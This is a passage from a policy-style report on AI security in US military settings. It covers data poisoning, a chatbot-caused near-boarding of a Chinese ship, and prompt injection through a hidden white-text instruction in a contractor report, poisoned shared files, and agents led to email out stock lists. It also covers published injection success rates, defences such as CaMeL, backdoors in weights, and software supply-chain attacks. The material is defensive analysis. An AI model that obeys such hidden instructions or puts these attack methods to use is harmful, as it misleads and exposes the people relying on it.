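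In *The Data Is the Target*, published in *Lawfare* and by Homeland Security Newswire, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that enemies will attack both the data that decision-support systems such as Maven learn from and the data they analyse. They argue that taking in more data makes a system more useful but also more exposed. Armed forces therefore have a reason to mix their own sensor and intelligence reports with commercial and public information, but outsiders can plant forged documents and synthetic pictures in the public information. An attack meant only to fool a targeting system could also harm civilians or escalate a conflict.

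Some evidence suggests that states are preparing for such attacks. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese forces are learning to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's systems and to swamp battlefield computers with noise. Their account is more specific than the doctrine of "intelligentized" war, but it describes training, not a successful attack.

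Some groups already try to feed false information to AI through public sources. ExecutiveGov describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that has tried to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite its pages. A chatbot that cites a page has probably looked it up while answering, so these citations are better evidence of a corrupted live feed than of poisoned training data.

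Bresnick and Probasco use a near miss at sea to illustrate the danger of mixing sources. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the boarding. They did so after finding the mistake, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

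Nothing in these accounts suggests that an enemy planted false data. A chatbot made an error and people wrongly trusted it, and everything known about the case comes from CNN's four anonymous sources. The ship's destination is also uncertain. Bresnick and Probasco say it was Iran, but CNN didn't specify one. To get the same result, an attacker would only need to get a convincing forgery into the public material, and the analyst's report would look just as professional.

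Comparing reports helps only if they are independent. Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that a launcher is in a certain wood, and that any report of one is four times as likely if the launcher is there. Three independent reports raise the chance to 88%. If all three trace back to one forged post, they count as a single report, and the chance is only 31%. An analyst can spot this if the system shows the original source of each report, but a display that says only "three sources" makes the forgery more persuasive.

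The staff can also watch for changes in the data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that slow changes usually mean drift, in which the world gradually diverges from the training data, and that abrupt changes more likely mean an attack. This rule is less reliable in war, because a patient enemy can introduce false reports slowly and a real offensive can make genuine data change abruptly.

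Live data can also become training data. If the developers save the drone's pictures with the detector's own labels and use them to train the next version, a decoy that fooled the detector enters the training set labelled as a real launcher. The agencies want the same checks on new data and user feedback as on the original training set. For the detector, that means people label the new pictures without first seeing its answers.

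## Protecting language models and agents from hidden instructions

A forged report can mislead the officer who reads it. If a language model reads it first, the forger can also include instructions for the model. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the model's weights or training data. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), attackers are already testing it as a way to steal sensitive information and get into networks.

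### A summary with a hidden instruction

Suppose a supply officer asks an AI assistant to summarise a contractor's report on repairs to five warehouses. According to the report, two roofs still leak. The contractor has hidden a sentence on the last page, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that summarises the report to state that all repairs are complete.

The officer can't see the sentence, but the assistant's software extracts all the text from the file, whatever its colour. It then joins the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request and the report into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts its reply one token at a time, and every token in the sequence, including those in the hidden sentence, can influence the prediction. If the model follows that sentence, the officer gets a summary that describes five roofs as sound.

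The software usually puts markers between the pieces, and developers train models to give the owner's and user's instructions priority over text in a file. This makes the model less likely to follow the hidden sentence but doesn't rule it out, because the model processes the markers and the report with the same weights. Programmers can send a database the command first and the data separately, so that it never treats a customer's name as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for data. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, describes the model as confusing data with instruction.

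Developers can't tell the model to ignore every instruction in a file, because many military documents consist of instructions. An officer who uploads an operations order and asks what her unit must do by Friday needs the model to base its answer on that order. The model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can word a hidden instruction so that it seems to belong.

### One file with many readers

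The contractor's report reaches one officer, but a file in a shared document store can reach everyone whose question brings it up. An assistant connected to such a store searches for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose 2,000 people ask about fuel rules each week, a planted file turns up in 30% of the searches, and the model follows its instruction in 2% of those cases. The number of manipulated answers each week is

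2,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 12

Staff can end the attack by deleting the file, but first someone has to notice that a dozen strange answers, each given to a different person, are related.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is moving the contents of GAMECHANGER, a search engine with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into its AI platforms. An attacker would probably find it harder to plant a file among official policies than in a folder anyone can add to. But a planted file would reach readers across the department, who would have good reason to trust the source.

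### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge ruled illegal in August.

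The portal had more than 1.7 million unique users by the end of August, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). About three weeks later, Stanley, who heads CDAO, said that up to 2 million people were using it each week (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*). Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure. Either about 300,000 people joined in those three weeks or the counts measure different things. Stanley estimated that only about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the portal opened.

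When GenAI.mil launched, users needed a military identity card and a computer on the Pentagon's unclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio. All three companies' models are cleared for Impact Level 5, a cloud-security standard that covers sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI says that data from the portal stays in the government's environment and isn't used to train its public models. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Pentagon and OpenAI officials don't want the portal's models used for combat, but that Stanley wants to extend the portal to higher classification levels.

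These measures control who can use the models and where the data goes, but not what a file contains. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists file uploads, retrieval from users' documents and answers based on web pages among the portal's features. Outsiders may have written any of that text. In BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some service members complain that the portal includes cached Google results by default, which could let an attacker without an account reach the model through a web page.

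TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* reports experts' warning that prompt injection could enable espionage if an attacker compromises a user's account or workstation. The warehouse attack works without compromising either. F5's *IL5/6 won’t save you* (2025) argues that injection also threatens models with read-only access to data on protected networks. F5 sells security products and gives no measurements, but the warehouse case supports its argument because that assistant only read a file and wrote a summary.

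A former defense official told Nextgov that DISA builds the environment for each model, while the National Security Agency (NSA) tests security by looking for ways that attackers might get in (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The official called the process "arduous", and the military version of ChatGPT took from February to the end of August. The article gives no test results, so it doesn't show how often hidden instructions succeed on GenAI.mil.

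### An earlier test of medical chatbots

The Pentagon had published somewhat more about a test that predated GenAI.mil. In autumn 2024, CDAO and the non-profit Humane Intelligence concealed the names of three well-known language models and asked volunteers to look for faults in them. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts took part, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). They used fictional patients to test the models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice.

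The participants reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including demographic bias, as a spokesperson confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025). Neither account gives the number of conversations, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The accounts also don't separate prompt injection from bias and other faults.

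The findings concern models from 2024 and are now out of date, but the method may stay useful for longer, since a doctor might notice a missing drug allergy in a summary that a security specialist could easily pass as correct. The organisers planned to turn the findings into data sets for testing future products.

### How often injection succeeds

AI companies and academic researchers have published success rates for these attacks, mostly for agents. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested a version of Claude that operates a web browser. Injections succeeded in 23.6% of attempts without added defences and 11.2% with them. Three months later, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), the company reported about 1% for a newer model with newer defences, and warned that even this was a meaningful risk. The two tests differed, so the fall from 11.2%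 to about 1% is only a rough measure of progress, and Anthropic was testing its own product in both.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Attackers can keep trying, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who plants 100 differently worded files has a 63% chance of at least one success.

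*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate reported by a vendor is therefore weak evidence of protection if it comes from tests against a fixed list of old attacks.

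All these tests date from 2025, and vendors have since released newer models. None of the tests covered GenAI.mil. A unit can roughly test its own assistant by hiding a harmless instruction, such as a request to include the word "marigold" in the summary, in 200 test documents. If the word never appears, the true success rate for that wording is probably below 1.5%. The unit should vary the wording and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. This test doesn't measure how well the assistant would resist an attacker who has spent weeks studying it.

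### When the model can act

A false summary does harm only if somebody relies on it. An agent can do harm before anyone reads its answer.

Suppose the supply officer's assistant can also search a shared drive and send email. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a line that names the tool and gives details such as an email address and an attachment. An ordinary program then carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. If the hidden sentence in the repair report leads the model to write the wrong line, the program may send the stock lists of three depots to a stranger. The officer asked only for a summary and may never check the outbox, so the email could go unnoticed.

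Researchers have caused such leaks in commercial products. ExecutiveGov describes one experiment in which injected text made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and another in which an injection took over a smart home system.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison warns against giving one agent access to private data, such as lists of parts in stock, along with exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft of the data, but an agent with no outside connection could still delete a record or order the wrong parts.

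CDAO reports "hundreds of thousands" of agents on GenAI.mil in the platform's first six months, while Edwards reports more than 100,000 custom agents in July 2026. Neither figure shows how many can do more than answer questions about a set of files. Some do more demanding work. *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, from MeriTalk, describes an agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. CDAO has also started an "Agent Network" with US Indo-Pacific Command, which is due to deploy its first targeting agents within a year. An enemy who could get a hidden instruction into the targeting agents' source material might influence which targets they propose.

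An agent that reads many sources can also produce a document more sensitive than any of them. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom, gave MeriTalk the hypothetical example of an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system could write an assessment of weaknesses that no single source contained. An attacker who successfully injected instructions into that agent would need to steal only the assessment.

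### Agents on a network of 600 organisations

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has similar concerns about classified networks. Its chief information officer, Edacheril Mathew, said at a 2026 conference in Tampa that roughly 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), which carries top-secret information. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*, he warned that agencies must set clear boundaries for autonomous systems, because one system's actions could otherwise have cascading effects across connected networks. He also expects AI agents, rather than people, to carry out future major cyberattacks.

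Mathew was speaking about agents in general, and the report gives no example of a cascade on JWICS. Prompt injection could start one even on a network with no connection to the internet, because intelligence agencies collect documents that their enemies wrote. Suppose an agent summarises a captured file and copies a hidden instruction into its summary. One agent at each of five other organisations reads the summary and has a 10% chance of copying the instruction into its own work. If this repeats with each new document, one affected document leads to 0.5 more on average, and the instruction soon dies out. If agents at 50 organisations read each document, with the same 10% chance of copying the instruction, one affected document leads to five more on average, and the instruction spreads.

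Most of this danger still lies ahead. DIA has put a language model called ChatDIA on JWICS, according to ExecutiveBiz, but Major General Robert Kinney, who assists the agency's director, told GovCIO Media & Research that work on agents is at a very early stage. He said DIA first has to develop ways to test agents and monitor them continuously. Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, warned at the Tampa conference that automated systems can make thousands of changes in a short time. People can't check each one, so the agencies need to set limits on agents before deploying them.

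### What the defences cost

| Defence | Cost in usefulness | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering incoming text | Delays, and false alarms over genuine orders | A reworded instruction gets through |
| Separating trusted from untrusted text | Some tasks fail, and the system takes more work to build | The summary itself may be false |
| Least privilege | The agent can't do jobs outside its permissions | An attacker misuses the permissions it has |
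| Human approval of actions | Staff time and slower work | A tired reviewer approves a bad action |

A filter is a program, often a second model, that searches incoming text for hidden instructions. The simplest version deletes invisible text, which would have stopped the contractor, but not if he had written the same sentence in visible text. A stricter filter has to tell an attacker's instructions from the many genuine ones in military documents. Users sent GenAI.mil more than 57 million prompts in roughly its first five and a half months, or nearly 350,000 a day. If a filter wrongly stopped 1% of them, staff would have about 3,500 false alarms a day.

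Marking untrusted text helps a model to recognise it, but the model may still follow instructions hidden in it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a stricter defence called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model processes the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break the owner's rules. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

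With suitable rules, CaMeL would prevent instructions hidden in the repair report from causing the stock lists to be sent to a stranger. It wouldn't stop the second model from falsely writing that all five roofs are sound, because the rules only block forbidden actions. The design also works poorly for a request such as "do whatever this order requires", since the plan then depends on the untrusted text.

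Least privilege means giving an agent only the files and tools that its task requires. An assistant that can only read one uploaded report and reply to one officer can't send stock lists to anyone. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, answers from selected approved procedures and system guidance, so outsiders have little chance to plant hidden instructions, but it can't help with questions those documents don't cover. Navy guidance similarly limits GenAI.mil by forbidding users to enter personal or health information. An injection can't leak medical records that were never uploaded, but this protection depends on many busy people following the rule.

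Human approval takes the most time, though the delay may be small for a task that produces a single result. An agent built for the White House's World Cup task force cut the time to write a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. With a five-minute check, it would still save 13.5 minutes. But if an agent takes 200 small steps a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take 100 minutes, and the reviewer will probably start approving steps without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for sending information outside the unit, deleting files or changing shared records. The reviewer should see the actual recipient and attachment, because a hidden instruction may also have shaped the model's description of them.

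A unit setting up an agent should start with least privilege, which limits the damage even when the model obeys the attacker. It should then require approval for the few actions that nobody can undo. Filters are worth adding because they catch crude attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' results are a good reason not to give an agent wider access just because it has a filter. These measures don't make a summary trustworthy, so someone should read the report itself or inspect the roofs before the supply officer moves anything into the two leaking warehouses.

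## Deciding what to put in a shared data catalogue

A file with a hidden instruction does the most harm where many people can find it, and the Pentagon has ordered its components to make their data much easier to find. This has helped the example detector's developers, who found the three brigades' photographs through a shared catalogue. An enemy who read the same entries would also know where the photographs are kept. The owner of a data set therefore has to decide whether to list it, how much the entry should reveal and who may open the data itself.

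### What the 2026 order requires

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January that requires its components to keep federated data catalogues, meaning that each component runs its own catalogue, which people elsewhere can search. Each catalogue must show what data the component holds at every level of classification, the interfaces through which other software can fetch them, and how to get access. Components had 30 days to send their current catalogues to CDAO, and the same deadline applied to intelligence data.

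CDAO can also direct the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, if consistent with security guidelines. A component that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify its refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering. Agreeing to share requires no justification, so a busy data owner with doubts will probably say yes.

The 2026 strategy enforces the May 2021 memorandum "Creating Data Advantage" and its five "data decrees". The decrees required components to share data as widely as possible, list them in a federated catalogue, provide automated interfaces, avoid storage that depends on one product, and protect the data with access controls, encryption and monitoring. The strategy sets deadlines for listing and releasing data but none for protecting them.

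### From Advana to the War Data Platform

The Pentagon has also been building a central data repository, Advana, although a catalogue can work without one. Breaking Defense traces Advana to 2019, when the comptroller's office began combining incompatible databases for a financial audit. By 2023 it had more than 72,000 users and was struggling to handle the load, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*. In 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) lost nearly 60% of its workers, and a planned upgrade to Advana stalled.

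A second memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), split Advana into three programmes. The War Data Platform supplies data in a standard form to AI agents and other applications. Advana for Financial Management supports the audit. A third team moves the remaining applications to the new platform or retires them. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the War Data Platform would be the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence.

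The platform is growing quickly. In July, the Department of War (2026) said it had more than 700 data sources and announced a contract to integrate over 1,500. By October, CDAO's data work covered 800 sources, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). In November, officials described recurring feeds from 70 critical financial systems, according to Vincent's *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (2026). The Pentagon also renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office that month, though ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes continue unchanged.

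Accenture Federal Services holds the integration contract, worth up to $821 million over five years. In DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026), former officials criticise the choice mostly over cost and slow progress, not security. The same article describes plans for secure pathways between the Pentagon's networks. These need particular care because a pathway that carries data up to a classified network can also carry false data, and a faulty one could leak secrets to a less secure network.

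### What an intruder can learn

A brigade's catalogue entry might read "14,000 aerial photographs of armoured vehicles in snow, January to March, file server 7", followed by the name of the captain in charge. An intruder who reads this entry learns, without opening any of the photographs, that the brigade flew drones that winter, which server to attack and who should receive a fake login page.

Entries and data sets can also be harmless one by one and secret in combination, which security officers call aggregation risk. Suppose an enemy wants to know which of 40 battalions will deploy next month. A vaccination schedule points to the right battalion and, by coincidence, to a quarter of the others. A list of early vehicle repairs points to the right one and a fifth of the others, and an order for winter clothing to the right one and a quarter of the others. If the coincidences are independent,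 the average number of wrong battalions on all three lists is

39 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/4 ≈ 0.5

Any one list leaves eight to ten wrong candidates. All three together leave only the right battalion 61% of the time.

Because of this problem, US secrecy rules allow officials to classify a compilation even if every part is unclassified. But somebody has to notice the combination first. With 800 sources there are 319,600 possible pairs, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than two and a half years of full-time work. With 1,500 sources there are over 1.1 million pairs. The battalion example combines three lists, and 800 sources can form 85 million groups of three.

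Starting from the secret is more practical. To keep deployment dates hidden, for example, the army would ask its logistics staff which data sets could reveal them, then stop ordinary accounts from opening all of those sets together. This works only for secrets that somebody has thought to protect in advance.

In wartime, though, there is pressure to share more data. Stanley testified that during the campaign against Iran his teams had opened two-way sharing of logistics and personnel data from two transport systems, GATES and TRAC2ES. GATES handles air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES handles the movement of patients. Commanders have good reason to want data from both, since they need to know whether an aircraft is available for the wounded. Someone who stole both sets of data might be able to estimate casualties in a particular place.

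Sharing a data set also makes it more valuable to anyone who wants to corrupt it. If the brigade had kept its photographs to itself, false labels would have spoiled only its own reports. Once other teams find the photographs through the catalogue, the labels can affect every model trained on them. If everyone relies on a "single source of truth", they may also have no independent source to reveal the error.

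### What a catalogue makes easier to defend

People can still pass around a data set that is left out of the catalogue. Defense One's sources said in August 2025 that officers were starting to hold on to data instead of putting them into Advana, and feared a return to emailing spreadsheets and PDFs. A Pentagon spokesperson called claims of dysfunction "unfounded". Once a spreadsheet has been emailed, its owner can't correct, delete or even count the copies. A catalogue that directs everyone to one maintained version removes most of the reason for making copies.

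The shared version is also easier to check. The brigade's entry can include a hash, a version number, the provenance record, warnings about gaps and the name of someone who can answer questions. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says that without such shared data the Pentagon falls back on poorly structured local data sets. He was talking about usefulness, but badly described data are also harder to defend, because people can't spot changes if they don't know what the original contained.

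The Pentagon had a similar idea in 2020. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later part of CDAO, was then working on 32 AI products. Nand Mulchandani, its technology chief, said the centre was exploring how sharing data and models could create a manifest, or list of contents, to help combat attacks that confuse algorithms or make them release sensitive information, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon actively working to combat adversarial AI*. For the detector, the manifest might list the photographs, the starting weights and the finished weights, each with a hash.

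Mulchandani described an exploration and did not say that a strategy would follow. A manifest, like a signature, can't reveal labels that were already false when someone listed the file. But once somebody noticed the false labels, the developers could use the manifest to look up who else has the same file.

### One bad data set and twelve models

Lineage is the part of a provenance record that links each version of a data set to the models trained on it, and those models to later ones that started from their weights.

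Suppose the brigade whose photographs had 500 launchers relabelled as lorries listed those photographs in the catalogue, and 12 models now depend on them. The teams behind five models, including the example detector, downloaded the photographs from the brigade. Four models were trained on a merged collection into which somebody had copied them. The other three started from the weights of one of those four, and their developers have never heard of the brigade.

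| How the false labels reached the model | Models | Withdrawn without lineage records | Withdrawn with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct download | 5 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Merged collection | 4 | Day 20 | Day 1 |
| Weights of an affected model | 3 | Two on day 60, one never | Day 1 |

Without lineage records, the brigade's download log leads to the first five models within a day. Finding the merged collection takes weeks of phone calls, and the last three models turn up only when someone recalls where their weights came from. If we count the days each model stays in use after the discovery, the total is

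5 × 1 + 4 × 20 + 2 × 60 = 205

and one model is still flying. With complete records the total is 12. The dates are invented, but the order is realistic, because each step away from the original data makes the connection harder to remember.

Incomplete records remove much of this advantage. If developers record each link 90% of the time, a search finds 90% of the models one link away, 81% of those two links away and 73% of those three away, or on average 9.9 of the 12. If they record only 70% of links, it finds 6.5. The training platform should therefore write the record automatically whenever a program reads a data set or loads weights. A form that developers fill in afterwards will have gaps, and the search results will still look complete.

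Once the affected models are found, the teams still have to repair them. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that extra training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place, so each team should go back to weights that predate the bad photographs and retrain from there. The team whose model was the starting point for the three later ones has to go first, or those models will inherit the fault again.

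The army also needs a rule for reports of bad labels that may be wrong. If it withdraws all 12 models at the first report, an enemy could put them out of use with a false one. The commander might instead withdraw only the models that help choose targets, attach a warning to the others and check a sample of labels within a day. To help the commander decide, the lineage record should show how much of the data each model used, because a model trained on three of the brigade's photographs is much less of a concern than one trained on all of them.

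Lineage records would also help an attacker, because anyone who can read them can see which data set feeds the most models and is therefore most worth poisoning. Few people need to search all the records, mainly incident investigators, and other developers need only the records for their own models.

### What auditors found in Advana

The Department of War Inspector General, which found weak passwords and unlocked screens in its 2020 audit of AI projects, has since examined how data reach Advana. Its *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), published on 7 May, describes Advana as a store of about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) of data from 437 source systems in at least 55 organisations. The auditors looked at 387 of these systems and left out 50 financial systems, which outside accountants check every year.

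| What the auditors checked | What they found | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing agreements | None for 78 of 387 systems | Confusion over who must act when data go bad |
| Access forms for privileged users | Faulty for 26 of 29 | An old account with more power than its holder needs |
| Validation of incoming data | No checks across the platform | Altered or missing records get in unnoticed |
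| Error notices | Not sent automatically to owners of source systems | A broken feed stays broken for longer |

The last column is an inference. The auditors tested whether data arrived accurate and complete, and they didn't look for intruders or report any.

Of the faulty access forms, 23 lacked a signature from a supervisor, security manager or data owner. Five supported only ordinary access for users who had privileged access. Fourteen belonged to contractors whose access dates had passed, in one case in May 2019. The auditors didn't check whether anyone had extended those dates, so some of the 14 may still have been entitled to access. One large source system, GDSS, had been connected for nearly three years before CDAO signed an agreement with its owner. Of the 20 controls the auditors tested, 15 were working, though most of those concerned whether a policy or plan existed.

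Validation checks would have helped less against sabotage than the finding suggests. Under the standard, a system should check incoming data, including its length, format and permitted values. These checks catch a corrupted file or a date in the wrong column, but they wouldn't catch a launcher relabelled as a lorry, because "lorry" is a permitted value in the right format. Someone has to compare a sample of labels with the photographs to catch that.

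The auditors made 12 recommendations and counted 10 as unresolved when they published their report. Management disagreed with only four of the 10. It agreed with five others, but the auditors found its answers incomplete. Its reply to the tenth is blacked out in the public version.

Management's main argument was that the auditors had misunderstood what Advana is for. Advana provides tools for people across the department to connect to and process data, and the people who build each connection are responsible for checking what comes through. Management said that every major source system contains some inaccurate or incomplete data, and that no general check could fix this. It plans to reserve sharing agreements for unusual cases, because the Pentagon wants to get as close as possible to "any authorized user for any authorized purpose". It also said that the access forms were four years old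 and that an automated process had replaced the old one.

Some of this is convincing, because the people who run a base's fuel system in Guam can tell whether a fuel figure is right and a central office can't. The age of the forms is a weaker defence. The auditors were asking whether anyone had reviewed old permissions, and old forms with expired dates are what they would expect to find if nobody had. An official who opens a chart in Advana also can't tell whether anyone has checked the figures behind it, and management refused to put up a banner warning users that data might be wrong, which would have taken very little work.

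The most worrying number for security is the some 10,000 people who, according to management's reply, can manage connections to Advana, mostly by writing their own code. Management said it couldn't practically review them all. The auditors had concentrated on 29 users with special privileges. One of the 10,000 can probably do less damage than one of the 29, but an attacker may not need special privileges to slip false records into a feed.

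A later examination was more favourable. The Department of War announced that outside auditors had given the War Data Platform a clean opinion for the period from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. They examined controls over financial reporting, an area in which CDAO already ran validation checks in the earlier audit. Both results can therefore be true. Neither shows how well the platform protects photographs, maintenance records or anything else an army might use to train a model, and the platform has added hundreds of sources since the inspector general's list of June 2024. (The counts may not be defined in the same way.)

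Officials also want to add sources faster. Defense One reported that security checks on a new source of training data could take months, while Stanley told Congress that one of his teams had met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Some of the time saved was probably paperwork. An owner who connects a source in a day can still use it provisionally but keep it out of training sets until someone has checked a sample.

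### Access by role, by attribute or by request

A catalogue can list a data set without giving everyone who sees the entry access to the data. There are three common ways to decide who gets access.

With access by role, a person's job determines what they can open, so every imagery analyst can open every imagery data set. With access by attribute, each time someone tries to open the data, a program checks facts such as their clearance, nationality, current project and computer against labels on the data. With access by request, the user explains why they need the data, and a data steward, who looks after the data set for its owner, approves or refuses.

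Suppose 1,000 people have the role of imagery analyst, 60 of them work on vehicle recognition and 12 need the brigade's photographs. Suppose also that an attacker has a 0.5% chance of stealing any given account in a year, independently of the others. If n accounts can open the photographs, the chance that the attacker steals at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Access by | Accounts that can open the photographs | Chance that an attacker steals at least one | What it costs | How it goes wrong |
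|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 1,000 | 99% | Little | People change jobs and keep the role |
| Attribute | 60 | 26% | Labels on all data, and up-to-date records on all users | A wrong label opens the data to the wrong people |
| Request | 12 | 6% | Stewards' time, and delays | Tired stewards approve everything, and approvals never expire |

Requests look safest in this table, but they are hard to sustain on a large platform. According to management's reply to the audit, Advana has roughly 2,000 data clusters and zones, and users with general access must apply separately for these. If each cluster or zone drew one request a week and each request took 15 minutes, the stewards would spend 500 hours a week on requests, the work of more than 12 full-time staff. The seven-day limit on justifying refusals gives stewards another reason to approve quickly.

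Attribute rules are the best of the three at dealing with aggregation. The stewards of the vaccination schedule, the repair list and the clothing order each approve a reasonable request because none of them can see the other two. A program that checks attributes can consider what the user has already opened and refuse the third list. Stanley's testimony describes a shared environment that hosts the War Data Platform and that the US, NATO and the European Union use to support Ukraine. A rule based on nationality can open the training records there to foreign partners and keep the rest closed.

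All three methods should treat read access and write access separately. Twelve teams may need to read the brigade's photographs, but hardly anyone needs to change them. If only two people at the brigade can alter the labels, and the second has to approve the first's changes, sharing the photographs with 12 teams exposes them to theft without making them any easier to poison.

The brigade could combine these methods for its photographs. Anyone with access to the catalogue would see "labelled aerial photographs of vehicles" and an office to contact. Users who pass an attribute check would also see the season, the unit and the interface, and could request access to the photographs for a fixed period. The order requires catalogues to expose interfaces and access mechanisms, but its wording allows the brigade to show the details only to people who have a use for them.

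A few data sets shouldn't appear even in this short form, because their existence is secret. If the brigade got some of its pictures from a camera that the enemy doesn't know about, the entry belongs in a catalogue on a classified network that few people can search. The owner should use this option sparingly, because developers who can't find a data set in the catalogue may get a copy from a friend at the brigade, and then nobody will know to warn them if the labels turn out to be false.

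## Choosing and checking open-source tools and models

The example detector's developers can ask a brigade who changed a label, but they can't check most of the detector's other components this way, because strangers wrote its training tools and trained its starting weights.

### What the detector takes from outside

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a CSET policy brief, uses Google's translation product to illustrate how little code an AI team writes itself. When Google's engineers rebuilt the product around neural networks, they cut it from 500,000 lines of code to 500. Those 500 lines rely on TensorFlow, which has 2.5 million.

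A library is a collection of ready-made code. Most machine-learning teams program in Python and download libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. One command installs a library and the other libraries it needs, called its dependencies. All this code runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, so a malicious line anywhere in it can read that person's files and passwords.

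Some attackers publish a malicious library under a name that people might type by mistake. Lohn counts at least 40 cases of this on PyPI from 2017 to 2020. In 2016 a student used the technique to get into 23 US government accounts and two military ones. Lohn's table of monthly downloads lists about 4 million for TensorFlow and only 15,798 for PyTorch. PyPI lists the real PyTorch library as "torch", so the small figure probably counts downloads by people who used the wrong name.

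Libraries also contain accidental errors. TensorFlow's security page listed 34 vulnerabilities for 2020, and a 2019 flaw in NumPy, which most machine-learning frameworks use, let attackers run any code they liked.

Lohn describes a flaw that would matter to a vehicle detector. Many classifiers need pictures of a fixed size, such as 299 by 299 pixels. Suppose a library shrinks a frame of 2,990 by 2,990 pixels by keeping one pixel from each block of 100. An attacker who alters only those pixels, 1% of the frame, controls the whole picture that reaches the model, while a person looking at the full frame still sees the original scene with some faint specks. In Lohn's example, a photograph of a university campus becomes a picture of a triceratops when shrunk. If the library averages each block instead, one altered pixel counts for only 1% of the block's average, and the attack mostly fails.

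Pre-trained weights can contain a backdoor, and the file that stores them can contain ordinary malware. Public data sets can have false labels, and some come with a loading script that runs on the user's computer.

A container image packs a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so it runs the same way on any machine. If the person who built the image used a bad library, every copy includes it. An old image also keeps flaws that the library's developers have since fixed.

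### Model files that run code

Many developers save models in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object in memory, and a step can call almost any Python function. Loading the file can therefore run hostile code before the developers have tested the model.

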